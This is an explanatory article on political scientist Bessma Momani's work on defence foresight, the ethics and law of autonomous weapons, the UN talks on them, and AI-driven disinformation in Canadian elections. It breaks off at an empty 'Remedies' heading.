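# Bessma Momani on AI, geopolitics and technology governance

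## Momani's career and the Defence and Security Foresight Group

Bessma Momani is a political scientist at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, Canada. Most of her research concerns international financial institutions and the Middle East. Since about 2019 she has also worked on technology and security, including how armed forces might use artificial intelligence (AI), how AI affects public debate, and how it affects the standing of countries that do not build the most powerful systems. AI is a small part of her output, and much of that part is joint work or essays and talks by other people in projects she directed.

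Open Canada's contributor page, *Bessma Momani*, lists her as a full professor at the University of Waterloo and a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in the same city. She was a 2026 fellow at the NATO Defence College in Rome, the alliance's centre for education and research. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she sat on the National Security Transparency Advisory Group from 2019 to 2022. The group advises the deputy minister of Public Safety Canada on how security and intelligence agencies can be more open about their work.

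CIGI has published much of her policy writing, from a 2007 paper on Canada's economic interests in the Middle East to a joint 2024 report on how the global order might evolve. CIGI is not a government body, but it receives government funding. The Department of National Defence lists $50,000 for CIGI in 2025–26 in *Funding Results*, for a report on quantum technologies, intellectual property and national security.

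Her main early subject was the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and attaches conditions to the loans. She wrote repeatedly about who runs it, covering American politicization of the Fund in 2004, its staff as the "missing link" in proposals for reform in 2007, and China's push for more say on its executive board in 2013. According to the Pierre Elliott Trudeau Foundation's *Bessma Momani*, she also worked as a consultant to the IMF's communications office and its Independent Evaluation Office. Her work on the Middle East overlaps with this subject in her first book (2006), on the IMF's negotiations with Egypt, and also covers Gulf diplomacy and Arab youth.

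When governments announce common rules for AI, a scholar with this background will want to know who drafted them, who pays for enforcement, and whether the officials in charge have enough staff to do the job. She will also expect formal membership to hide large differences in power. Those differences matter for Canada, the usual example of a middle power, a state that cannot dominate world politics alone but can influence it through alliances, institutions and expertise. Momani co-edited a book on the subject, *Middle Power in the Middle East*, with the political scientist Thomas Juneau in 2022. Training in political science does not teach a scholar to judge whether an AI system works as its makers claim, so she needs technical colleagues for that. Momani has sometimes worked with such colleagues, including the mathematician Michele Mosca, with whom she wrote an article on quantum technologies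 in defence.

### A defence network with no technology team

From 2019 to 2022, Momani directed the Defence and Security Foresight Group (DSF Group), a network of academics in Canada and abroad that advised Canada's Department of National Defence on future security problems. Just before that, she led a smaller project of the same kind. The University of Waterloo (2018) announced that she had won funding from the department's earlier engagement programme and planned to provide the department with quick answers from experts, foresight analysis and early warnings.

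The DSF Group got its money from that programme's successor, Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS). The Department of National Defence launched MINDS in June 2019 and raised its budget for academic outreach from $500,000 to $4.5 million a year, according to its report on the programme's first year, *Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS)*. MINDS pays for three-year research networks, expert briefings, scholarships, urgent advice and one-off grants of up to $50,000. Ten teams applied in the first competition for networks, and the department chose three, based at Waterloo, Trent and Concordia universities.

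The Government of Canada's grant record, *Defence and Security Foresight (DSF) Group*, lists an agreement worth $250,000 that ran from 1 October 2019 to 31 March 2021. But the Department of National Defence puts the funding for each network at $750,000 over three years, and Momani lists the same sum in her CV. The smaller figure is exactly a third of the larger, so the published agreement may cover only part of the grant.

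On its website the Defence and Security Foresight Group describes five regional teams, each with two academics in charge:

- North American security, including the future of NORAD, the joint Canadian and American air defence command
- sub-Saharan Africa and peace operations
- European NATO, including the threat from Russia
- the Middle East and North Africa
- the Asia Pacific

Another team, led by Maya Eichler of Mount Saint Vincent University, worked across all the regions on gender-based analysis plus (GBA+), the federal government's method for checking how a policy's effects vary with people's gender and other characteristics. Momani co-wrote two articles, published in 2019 and 2020, on how the defence department and the armed forces put GBA+ into practice.

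None of the founding teams was devoted to technology. The subject came up in the regional teams' work, for example in the European team's interest in Russian disinformation, and at individual events such as a public roundtable on cybersecurity in the first year.

Each year the department publishes a list of "policy challenges", and applicants for MINDS funding must tie their proposals to at least one of them. The DSF Group took on three. "Anticipating Future Challenges" was about how the security environment, alliances, military capabilities and technology would change over 10, 20 and 50 years. "Evolving Role of Major Powers" covered the aims of Russia and China and how other states were responding. "The Future of Capacity Building" covered the training and support that Canada gives to other countries' forces. Technology was therefore one item within one of the group's three challenges. The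 2019–20 list also included "The Role of Artificial Intelligence", which the Concordia network, led by Kash Khorasani, took on.

The DSF Group spent most of its first year preparing. The team leads travelled to Washington in January 2020 to train with Mathew Burrows, who ran the foresight programme at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The group also picked sixteen doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows to write policy briefs under its members' guidance. In its second year, according to the Department of National Defence's *MINDS Annual Report 2020-2021*, the group held webinars on GBA+, produced special reports and readily answered the department's requests for information.

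### How foresight works

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, which planners use to test their present plans and assumptions. Among the group's papers, the fullest account of the method is *Cyber Futures* (2020) by Alex Wilner, who teaches international affairs at Carleton University and previously worked at Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office. Wilner starts from the premise that nobody can predict the future and that planners who prepare for only one version of it risk being surprised.

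Wilner sorts futures by how far they depart from what people now expect, using AI as his example. In the expected future, security work continues to rely on human analysts. In a probable future, AI helps those analysts collect and interpret intelligence. In a possible one, AI directs military operations instead of only assisting with them. The broadest category, the "plausible", includes anything people can imagine, such as a world in which those who have AI enslave those who do not. Wilner adds that the boundaries between these categories shift as technology changes, and they have shifted since he wrote. By 2024–25, buying military AI had become a practical concern, and the Department of National Defence was paying the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to study how governments should do it.

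The practical work has four stages, and Wilner's material on digital identity is a convenient example. Most of that material came from four of his graduate students: Jenn Spencer, Marion Agier, Veronica Driscoll and Wesley Dionne.

Analysts begin with a domain map, a diagram of everything that might be relevant to the topic. They work through society, technology, environment, economics, politics and values, because changes that surprise specialists often start outside their field. The students' map of cybersecurity included digital identity as well as more obvious entries such as threats, regulation and finance.

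Then they scan for "weak signals", early and often isolated signs of change. Singapore had an app that let people use their fingerprints or faces to access public services. A reporter had fooled a phone's face recognition with a 3D-printed copy of his own head. There was also the idea of using brainwaves as a password.

In the third stage, the analysts combine related signals into an insight, a claim about a larger force. Here the claim was that weak identity checks allow fraud and data breaches, and that new biometric data, linked to national identity systems, might be a remedy.

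Finally, they write scenarios, which are short fictional accounts of a future year. Wilner offers two for 2035. In one, Canadians carry an implant the size of a postage stamp that ties their DNA to a single online identity. AI and quantum computing protect the national database, and cybercrime nearly disappears. In the other, decades of attacks have led governments to take critical services off the internet, and armed couriers carry sensitive data from place to place.

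Wilner wants officials to use both scenarios in tabletop exercises to test current policies, though his paper does not carry out these exercises. In an example that is not Wilner's, a department might assume that public services should keep moving online. That assumption does well in the first scenario but fails in the second. An official who sees this might keep a paper or in-person alternative running, without having to believe that either scenario will happen.

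Foresight is good at exposing unquestioned assumptions while there is still time to act. But it gives no probabilities, and a scenario is not evidence about the technology it describes. Wilner's implant scenario assumes that the identity system is infallible, so it cannot help anyone decide whether biometric security would work. The results also depend heavily on who does the scanning and where they look. Wilner says that his own material is far from exhaustive and that scanners usually favour technological signals because new technology so often drives change elsewhere.

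Foresight is also hard to evaluate afterwards. If a forecaster gives many events an 80 per cent chance, anyone can check whether about 80 per cent of them happened. This test doesn't work for foresight scenarios, because they aren't predictions. Wilner distinguishes the two activities and places forecasting on a scale of days, weeks or months. The department was less careful. In its agreement with the DSF Group, the Government of Canada describes the work as "near- and mid-term forecasting research". Anyone judging the group's advice would first have to settle whether it was supposed to be doing foresight or forecasting.

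### Defence money and the choice of questions

Any influence the Department of National Defence has on the DSF Group's research is more likely to come when researchers choose a question, and there is no public sign that the department interfered with the group's conclusions. The department writes the list of challenges after consulting its senior leadership. Applicants fit their proposals to the list, and a committee of senior defence representatives reviews the recommendations for funding. The department says the list also guides all the programme's other spending.

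The wording of the AI challenge shows how this might work. The Department of National Defence asked how the armed forces could be "better positioned to leverage" AI, which legal and ethical considerations they should be aware of, how to reduce bias from machine learning, and how adversaries would use the technology. These are sensible questions, but they presuppose that the Canadian forces will use AI. A researcher could argue on ethical grounds that Canada should give up certain military uses altogether, but that would go against the call's emphasis on using AI, and a network that hopes for renewal has a reason to avoid making that argument.

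However, the department presents MINDS as a way to have its assumptions questioned, and in 2020–21 it added challenges on the unflattering subjects of sexual misconduct and hateful conduct in its own ranks. Funding can also widen a research agenda. MINDS required every applicant to take account of GBA+, which some security scholars would otherwise have left out. Still, the concern is common in universities. The University of Regina, in its *Research Security Weekly Update* (2026), expected more internal debate about ethical boundaries and academic autonomy as defence research funding grows.

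### After 2022

The DSF Group seems to have ended with its three-year grant. Momani's CV gives 2022 as the last year of her directorship. *Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security* (Department of National Defence, 2022) describes the group's workshops, webinars and policy briefs in 2021–22, but its list of networks chosen for the following year includes Trent's as a returning network and omits the DSF Group. The department's list of funded networks, which now runs to 2026–27, has no later entry for the group. The University of Waterloo keeps the group's publications in its online archive (*Defence and Security Foresight Group*). Whether the group applied for renewal is unclear.

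Some of the DSF Group's people continued in other MINDS networks. Eichler became a co-director of one on military culture. Wilner, one of the group's authors, became a co-director of Triple Helix, which studies emerging technologies and their military use. The DSF Group had no separate team for that subject.

Grant records do not show whether later defence money paid for AI work by Momani. Her CV lists a defence grant of $38,700 for 2022–2024 without giving its subject. The Department of National Defence lists $49,815 for the University of Waterloo in 2024–25 for a workshop on international partnerships in AI, quantum and other technologies, but does not name the organiser. The Government of Canada's *NATO Defence College Fellowship* records a MINDS grant of $100,000 to Momani for five months of research in Rome on "defence and security issues related to NATO and Canada", which may or may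 not include AI. Her publications are better evidence of her work on AI, beginning with an essay series on automated warfare that she edited at CIGI in 2022 with Aaron Shull and Jean-François Bélanger.

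## The 2022 essay series on automated warfare

The series grew out of six webinars that Momani and Bélanger, both then in Waterloo's political science department, ran with the university's Waterloo.AI Institute. According to the University of Waterloo's *The Ethics of Automated Warfare and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Momani moderated the first panel, in May 2021, and the organisers already planned to turn the webinars into a CIGI series. The DSF Group partnered on that panel, and one of the panel's three speakers, Matthew Kellett, came from the Department of National Defence. Later webinars covered the future of warfare, the laws of armed conflict, morality, responsibility when AI fails, and whether people expect too much of AI.

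The organisers wrote in their announcement of the second webinar that AI in warfare was "here to stay" and that the question was no longer whether to automate war. Some of the speakers disagreed. Laura Nolan and Jack Poulson, software experts who had left large technology companies because they thought the work was unethical, spoke at the webinar on morality. The Ploughshares Monitor's *Why AI-controlled weapons are a bad idea* (2021), an attendee's account, includes one of Nolan's examples. A programmer can tell a machine not to attack people who surrender, but cannot prepare it for every way people surrender. Someone who is injured or tied up may be unable to raise their arms.

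CIGI published five essays in 2022, with an introduction by Momani, Shull and Bélanger. Global Security Review's *AI and the Future of Deterrence* (2022) dates the opening essay to 28 November. In the long extract from the introduction in The Living Library's *The Ethics of Automated Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, the three editors mostly summarise the contributors. Their own claims are brief. They call data the fuel of AI and of the wider digital transformation of war. They also warn that AI is fragile and can behave in unexpected ways, which they set against the hope that autonomous weapons will help armies obey the law. (An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it.)

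The editors do not always distinguish their own views from those of contributors. Right after summarising Marijan, for example, they call for monitoring weapons exports to states that would use the weapons under a looser chain of command. That recommendation could be hers, theirs or both.

### Deterrence, drones and data

Alex Wilner, who had written the DSF Group's guide to foresight, contributed an essay on deterrence, which means persuading an adversary not to attack by making an attack look unlikely to succeed or too damaging to the attacker. According to the editors' summary in The Living Library, countries disagree about how much autonomy to give AI in a conflict, and those more willing to take humans out of decisions could gain a strategic advantage.

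The advantage would presumably come from speed. If one side's missiles fire as soon as software detects an attack, while the other side's fire only after an officer approves, the second side may lose the exchange. It therefore has a reason to remove the officer, even if both sides would prefer to keep humans in charge. But speed helps only when the software is right, and a system that answers a false alarm within seconds could start a war. Global Security Review lists escalation and misperception among the risks in Wilner's subject.

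Wilner also expected trouble between allies. Their technology differs widely, which makes it hard for their forces to work together, and their ethical standards differ too. This could matter a great deal to Canada, because a Canadian officer in NORAD might one day have to act on the output of an American system that Canada's rules would not allow.

James Rogers wrote about the spread of drones up to 2040. He saw Ukraine's drone strikes on the much larger Russian army as a warning to Western militaries, because the strikes showed how drones can help the weaker side. He also expected insurgents, terrorists and criminal gangs to acquire the technology. According to the University of Southern Denmark's *James Rogers* (2021), around 57 non-state groups had already used drones in combat, and at least 102 countries had military drones.

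Those figures are for drones in general, including remotely piloted ones. Ukraine's success is also weak evidence of what a militia could do, because Ukraine is a state with an army and foreign backers. Still, Rogers's argument does not depend on autonomy. It also shows a limit of any treaty between governments. In *Future Threats*, Rogers (2021) included weaponised commercial drones in the problem, and armed groups can get those without buying from an arms manufacturer.

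Eleonore Pauwels wrote about tampering with an adversary's data. An attacker might alter biometric records or a genomic database, or insert false data into the satellite images that commanders use to follow a battle. Pauwels placed such operations in the "grey zone" of hostile acts that fall short of armed conflict. She pointed out that states had no agreed definition of a cyberattack under international humanitarian law, which limits how parties to a war may fight and protects civilians.

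UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, found that states continue to disagree about the meaning of "attack" and about whether digital data is an "object". The second disagreement matters because the law forbids attacks on civilian objects. If data counts as an object, an army that erases a country's land registry during a war may have attacked a civilian object. If it does not, the law may protect the registry's building but not its records.

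### Who answers for a mistaken strike

Rebecca Crootof's essay is about the lack of legal accountability when armed forces unintentionally harm civilians. In an invented example, an army launches a drone that can search an area for rocket launchers and attack them by itself. A commander approves the mission at noon, based on intelligence that only enemy vehicles use a certain road. At two o'clock, the software mistakes a plumber's van with pipes on its roof for a launcher, and the drone fires, killing four civilians.

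The rule that seems to apply is in Article 48 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets out, it requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 57 adds a duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. The van was not a military objective, yet it is hard to find anyone whom the law would hold responsible:

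- **The commander** approved a type of target on a particular road and knew nothing of the van. Courts generally convict people of war crimes only for acts they committed with intent or knowledge, or in some cases recklessly.
- **The operator** who launched the drone followed an apparently lawful order and never saw the van.
- **The programmers** wrote the software long before the war. They may not even have known its purpose, since developers often don't, according to The Ploughshares Monitor.
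- **The software** cannot commit a crime. This also blocks the doctrine of command responsibility, under which commanders answer for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented or punished.
- **The state** answers for its armed forces, and *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) argues that military AI raises no unique problems in this branch of law. But a state owes reparations only if it broke a rule. On a common reading, a reasonable mistake after proper precautions breaks none.

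If a human pilot in the aircraft made the same mistake, the legal result would be much the same, and the victims' families might still have no claim. Crootof's main point is that the gap existed before AI. New technology adds distance between a human decision and its effects. In the van case, the commander is far away, two hours pass between approval and attack, and software makes the final selection.

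Lawyers disagree about the remedy. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want courts to adapt command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". They prefer this to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Strict liability looks more useful in the case of the van, because the families could receive compensation whatever the commander knew. A prosecutor using the "digital subordinate" doctrine would presumably still have to show that the commander should have seen the danger.

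Whether the commander should have foreseen the deaths depends partly on what share of the vehicles on the road were launchers. The announcement for the webinar on AI failures described a hypothetical system that identifies its targets correctly 95 percent of the time. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the road, 20 of them are launchers, and the software is right about 95 percent of launchers and 95 percent of civilian vehicles. It will flag 19 launchers and 49 of the 980 civilian vehicles, so nearly three in four of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. If half the vehicles were launchers, only one in twenty of those flagged would be civilian. A commander who knew these figures and used the system on the busy civilian road could hardly call the deaths an accident.

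The decisive error might therefore lie with whoever tested the software, supplied the old intelligence or chose the road. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) similarly argues that most targeting errors will probably come from a chain of human and machine mistakes, so accountability has to cover the whole system of people and equipment.

### Precision and human judgment

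Supporters of autonomous weapons think the weapons could save civilians. According to Heller (2023), governments develop them for their precision, their speed and the protection they give a military's own forces. Protecting soldiers may also help civilians. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, whereas an army can program a machine to wait and accept the risk of losing it. David Deptula, of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies in Virginia, argues that many proposed restrictions are ill-informed and would put more lives at risk. He writes that autonomous weapons, when used by experienced operators who know the law, can serve the aims of the people who want to ban them.

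Branka Marijan, a senior researcher at the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, rejected this case in her essay for the series, "Autonomous Weapons: The False Promise of Civilian Protection". She wanted regulations that require a certain level of human control. In *Branka Marijan*, a CDA Institute interview, she accepted that precision is important but pointed out that armed forces have often used precise weapons carelessly, and that precision can't make a target legitimate.

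That is a good reply to the claim that precision alone protects civilians. It is less effective against Deptula, who assumes well-trained operators. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare civilian deaths from autonomous and human-controlled attacks in similar conditions, but armed forces rarely publish the data.

Recent strikes do not settle the question either. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan discusses a 2026 American strike on a girls' school in southern Iran that killed at least 157 people. Many suspected AI-assisted targeting, but later reporting pointed to outdated intelligence. She also discusses Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student killed in an American strike in Iraq in 2024. An investigation by *The Independent* and the monitoring group Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials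 acknowledged AI-assisted targeting, but that acknowledgement does not establish that AI caused his death. The school strike does fit Marijan's argument about precision, since an accurate weapon can still hit the wrong target if the intelligence is outdated.

According to the editors' paraphrase, Momani also predicted in her 2022 essay that AI would probably not surpass human judgment for many decades, if ever. As a claim about AI in general, this now looks much too confident, because four years later the best systems outperform most specialists on many problems in mathematics and programming.

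Military judgment is harder to test than a mathematical proof, which a computer can check. No similar check exists for a commander's decision that destroying an ammunition store justifies the danger to the families next door. Enemies also try to deceive whoever is choosing the targets. AI may already be better than people at some parts of the job, such as searching images for vehicles, without being better at the whole job. The remaining human advantage may not last for decades.

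A rule requiring human control would be fragile if it depended on that forecast, because the case for the rule would disappear once machines judged better. Marijan makes a stronger case in 2026. She now worries that AI produces recommendations faster than people can question them, so that human approval becomes a formality. She wants commanders to have the time, training and authority to reject a recommendation, and states to keep records that let independent reviewers trace decisions. In the van case, such records would at least show who knew about the error rate. The difficulty, as in Wilner's essay, is that a state that gives its officers more time may fear losing to one that doesn't.

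### What the students proposed

A workshop in early 2023 and a set of student policy briefs followed the essays. The University of Waterloo's *AI, Ethics, and Warfare Series* lists nine briefs, including one on AI-backed disinformation. The weapons briefs acknowledge a MINDS grant, so defence money supported AI work in one of Momani's projects after the DSF Group's three-year grant. The opinions in them are the students' own, although two students thank Momani for editing their text.

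Khursheed (2023), in *Canada Needs to Develop Policy on the Use of AI-Based Weapons*, argued that Canada had never released a formal position on autonomous weapons. He proposed common standards with NATO allies and a joint committee of the defence and foreign affairs departments to write a Canadian position. His premise is slightly overstated, because Dragusin (2023), in *Mapping the Path to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation in Canada*, noted that the government's 2019 foreign affairs mandate supported a ban. Canada therefore had a stated aim but no policy on what its armed forces could buy or use.

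In *Running out of Time for the Desecuritization of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Okello and Niazi (2023), the students who thanked Momani, wanted Canada to help revive the stalled UN talks and win support from African states, whose views they thought the talks neglected. Their brief is inconsistent about the goal. They advise Canada not to try to prohibit the weapons and call existing law an adequate general framework, but later recommend a treaty prohibiting weapons without human monitoring.

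Ashley Ferreira, a physics and astronomy undergraduate, asked whether explainable AI (methods that show why a model produced its output) could make military systems safer, a technical question that the editors' introduction had not explored. In *Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence to the Ethics of Automated Warfare*, Ferreira (2023) thought such methods could expose bias and likely failures before deployment. But explanations can be wrong or misleading, and a plausible one may lead an operator to trust a bad recommendation. She advised Canada to begin with lower-stakes tasks, such as flagging unusual intelligence for an analyst, and to leave final decisions to a person who can be held accountable.

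### The UN talks and Canada's position

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty through which states restrict particular weapons. The convention's group of governmental experts has discussed them since 2016, according to Martin's *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*. In 2023 the parties told the group to work out the elements of an agreement by their review conference in November 2026. The result was a "rolling text", a draft set of prohibitions and regulations.

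Support for the text grew quickly. Brazil led 42 states in backing negotiations on it in September 2025, and by March 2026 more than 70 states backed them. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states favoured binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

That was not enough, because the convention works by consensus and a few states can stop the rest. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Under the compromise, countries have two years to suggest regulations, which could be binding or optional,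 according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

The supporters could instead negotiate a treaty among themselves. Canada led a similar effort that produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, after talks under the same convention fell short. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out some of the countries most able to build the weapons.

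Canada has been reluctant to lead this time. Martin, writing before the November conference, calls its approach "studied ambiguity". Canada has voiced support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and has submitted working papers on algorithmic bias and legal regulation. But it has avoided concrete support for negotiating new binding obligations and has put no meaningful limits on its own forces' use of AI. Martin thinks Canada should back the rolling text, which closely matches Canada's stated goals. It is unclear whether Canada changed its position at the conference.

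Ottawa could also act without waiting for the UN. An article in the magazine Policy Options (2025) proposes that Canada refuse to use AI-assisted weapons that select and attack people without a human decision, and that it require suppliers to hand over event logs when something goes wrong. The refusal would rule out the drone in the van case if its target were a person, but would still allow a system that recommends hundreds of targets a day to an officer who approves each one in seconds.

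## AI, disinformation and Canadian democracy

Momani's main article on AI and public debate is about the security of Canadian elections. She wrote it for Policy Options with Shelly Ghai-Bajaj, a postdoctoral fellow at Waterloo who studies diasporas and social media. The University of Waterloo's *Publications* page dates it to 5 March 2024, a few weeks before India's general election and about a year before Canada's, so readers can check some of its forecasts against later events.

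The article is a short opinion piece, without original data, about disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone spreads deliberately. People who pass it on without meaning to deceive are spreading misinformation. The article discusses AI fairly late, after an argument about foreign states, diasporas and chat apps that would mostly hold without AI.

### How a false video would travel

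For example, a fake video could appear a week before a Canadian election, showing an election official telling staff to throw away ballots from a district where many voters speak Punjabi.

In a Policy Options article, Momani and Ghai-Bajaj argue that the low costs and high returns of disinformation turn even weak actors into serious threats. More experienced states, such as Russia, China and Iran, work through intermediaries and use content farms in other countries. Investigators who trace a disinformation video might therefore get no further than a contractor in a third country.

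The video can benefit its sponsor without changing the result. The sponsor gains something if the losing side's supporters believe that officials threw ballots away, even if officials counted every vote. This is the most important step in the argument and the hardest to test, because researchers have to measure trust over several years as well as look at who won.

The video might reach Canada through the United States. The authors mention the "convoy experience", the 2022 truckers' protest against COVID-19 rules, as a case in which American right-wing ideas influenced Canadians. If an American commentator shares the video as further proof that elections are rigged, Canadian followers will already have heard that claim.

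Diaspora communities may encounter the video twice because they follow media from their home countries as well as from Canada. A Punjabi speaker in Ontario might see it on a channel based in India and then hear about it from a neighbour. The two sources can seem to confirm each other independently, even though both go back to the same fabrication.

When someone forwards a misleading video to a family WhatsApp group, end-to-end encryption prevents anyone outside the group from reading the messages. Fact-checkers don't know the video is there, and a correction on a public site may never reach the people who saw it. The paper adds that people may judge content differently when it comes from someone they know and trust.

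Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, makes all this easier. One person could make Punjabi, Mandarin and Arabic versions of the video in an afternoon. Momani and Ghai-Bajaj make their point about translation and narrow targeting in relation to states in the Global South, but it readily applies to a country with as many languages as Canada.

### Evidence from private chats

The authors' claims about diasporas draw on earlier research. Momani leads the Digital Information, Security, and Resilience (DISR) Research Group at Waterloo, which has surveyed Arab, Chinese and South Asian Canadians about chat apps and held focus groups with them.

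In the DISR Research Group's *Who is Sharing Disinformation on Chat Apps?*, 79 per cent of respondents said they did not know everyone in their chat groups, and over 44 per cent named anonymous people as the largest source of disinformation. Even when a cousin shares a video in a trusted family group, as in the example, the cousin might have got it from a stranger in a group of several hundred people.

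According to the DISR Research Group's *The Impacts of Mis/Disinformation*, 44 per cent of respondents had suffered emotional distress because of online disinformation, and 53 per cent believed it contributed to discrimination. Focus group participants said correcting falsehoods was exhausting and sometimes got people excluded from chats. The group calls this a "double burden" because these communities must both fight disinformation among themselves and live with the prejudice it causes outside.

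The survey relies on people's own reports, and someone who believed the ballot video would not report having seen disinformation, so it can't show how much false content circulates or how many people it persuades. A witness told MPs that people who use private messaging apps tend to be exposed to more misinformation and to believe more of it (openparliament.ca). That is a correlation, and people who already distrust the mainstream news may be more likely to get their news from chats. Mimizuka, Glover and colleagues (2026) interviewed 61 Chinese, Indian and Mexican Americans in Texas for *I Don't Even Watch News (Voluntarily) on WeChat* and described their exposure as "socially compelled". People who join a group to keep up with relatives can't easily leave it over the news shared there.

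Encryption is only part of the difficulty, since WeChat does not use end-to-end encryption and outsiders can read its public channels. During the 2021 election, false claims about a proposed foreign influence registry circulated there and in Chinese-language media, targeting Kenny Chiu, the Conservative MP who had proposed it. According to DFRLab's *An existential threat* (2025), the lab, which traces online influence campaigns, was already investigating the claims that November. To see such material sooner, Canadian officials need people who read Chinese more than they need a way around encryption.

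### The forecasts and the elections

Momani and Ghai-Bajaj wrote that Bangladesh's ruling Awami League no longer had to rely on autocratic rule alone, because it could discredit the opposition with cheap deepfakes, which are realistic fabrications of real people. Mass protests drove out the party's leader, Sheikh Hasina, five months after the article appeared, so any deepfakes the party used did not keep it in power.

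They also thought India's 2024 election might be the world's largest democratic experiment with generative AI in campaigning. India has more voters than any other democracy, so even moderate use by its parties could have made this true. The forecast was about how much parties would use AI, and the election result can't show whether AI changed anyone's vote. Tenove, McKay and Tworek conclude in *Canadian Policy Responses to Artificial Intelligence–Generated Threats to Democratic Elections* that AI has not yet decisively changed an election outcome.

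The authors were more confident that AI in India's campaign would affect other countries. The best-documented case involving India in Canada's 2025 election began in Canada. AI-generated articles gave false figures for the wealth of the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, and the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. The Times of India and the Hindustan Times republished such figures, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* (2025). Chatbots kept repeating false claims about the leaders' assets after fact-checkers published a correction.

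The article warned of "potentially calamitous" consequences for Canada from generative AI. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group that monitored the campaign, found no evidence of significant covert foreign interference and judged that AI had little immediate effect on the election.

For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran an AI-image detector on 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit from the week of the vote. It flagged 5.9 per cent of the images. In a test on similar images, the detector caught 77.9 per cent of the fakes and passed 99.2 per cent of the real pictures. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the share only to about 6.6 per cent. Deepfakes received 0.5 per cent of all views on X, and politically harmful ones received 0.1 per cent.

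The study did not cover video, Facebook or private chats, so it would have missed most of the invented ballot video's spread. It also found that realistic fabricated images, though rare, drew more views than most other political fakes, so one convincing fake the day before a vote could do harm even if the average is low.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory found 100 Facebook pages running fraudulent advertisements during the campaign, many with fake news stories or deepfakes of Carney promoting an investment scheme. More than 100,000 Canadians probably saw the most popular one. But the advertisers mainly wanted money, and about three-quarters of the 770 comments the researchers examined pointed out that the advertisements were fake.

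The closest real counterpart to the ballot video is the false story linking Carney to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. People spread AI-generated images of the two men alongside a genuine 2013 photograph of Carney with Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell at a music festival. The Russian state outlet RT shared photographs of Carney with Maxwell early on. New accounts on RedNote, a Chinese platform, repeated the claim for Chinese-speaking Canadians, though most of their posts got only a few likes. On X the story got over 19 million views, and a heckler raised it at a Carney rally.

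The story spread in several of the ways that Momani and Ghai-Bajaj describe, but accounts that looked fake or coordinated generated only 0.73 per cent of its views on X. Popular right-wing influencers were mostly responsible for spreading it, and Momani and Ghai-Bajaj's article barely discusses such influencers.

Doubts about the count also spread without much help from AI or foreign states. After the vote, 28 per cent of Canadians said they had heard that the election was rigged. One popular claim was that officials could alter ballots because voters marked them in pencil. Over the campaign, trust in Elections Canada fell from 64 to 61 per cent among Conservatives and rose from 89 to 94 per cent among Liberals. Some of that gap may reflect who won. Overall, nearly four in five Canadians still trusted the agency.

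### The foreign interference inquiry

Three months before that election, Justice Marie-Josée Hogue published the final report of Canada's public inquiry into foreign interference in the 2019 and 2021 elections. She called information manipulation, "whether foreign or not", the single biggest risk to Canadian democracy and an existential threat. She did not think interference changed who won either election, although it may have affected a few districts.

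Her conclusion can therefore be true even if AI has never decided an election. In the passage Global News quotes, disinformation threatens democracy by "fostering distrust, creating division and preventing compromise". This is close to Momani and Ghai-Bajaj's view that gradual exposure to polarizing stories does more damage than one would expect from looking only at elections.

But the inquiry did not show that disinformation is the largest risk. Q107's *Why Hogue thinks disinformation is democracy's greatest threat* points out that Hogue's 860-page report never explains exactly how disinformation outranks the other risks. To show that, she would have needed to compare it with risks such as foreign governments' intimidation of people in Canada. Her judgment deserves weight because she had read secret intelligence and heard more than 150 witnesses, but the 2025 figures on trust give it only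 limited support.

The evidence for an existential threat from AI in particular is weaker. In *Safeguarding Canadian Democracy*, Amandé and Yllescas (2026) cite figures from the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, showing that cases of AI-driven election interference worldwide rose from one in 2021–2023 to 102 in 2023–2024. The increase is good evidence that more people are attempting to interfere in elections, but it doesn't show that their attempts are working.

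In early 2026, David Morrison, the deputy foreign minister, similarly told MPs that the government's election monitors had seen no significant use of AI to interfere in the 2025 vote, according to Global News' *As AI 'very quickly' blurs truth and fiction*. He thought it was only a matter of time. Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina expected deepfakes about Canada from the American administration and its allies. The White House had just been accused of using AI to make an arrested protester appear to be crying. McQuinn's worry about a government making the content itself differed from that of Momani and Ghai-Bajaj, who had worried about American ideas spreading to Canada.

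The findings from the 2025 election may not hold for the next one. AI video generators that could match voices to pictures came out just after the vote, and the Media Ecosystem Observatory expects deepfakes to be harder to detect next time.

### Remedies

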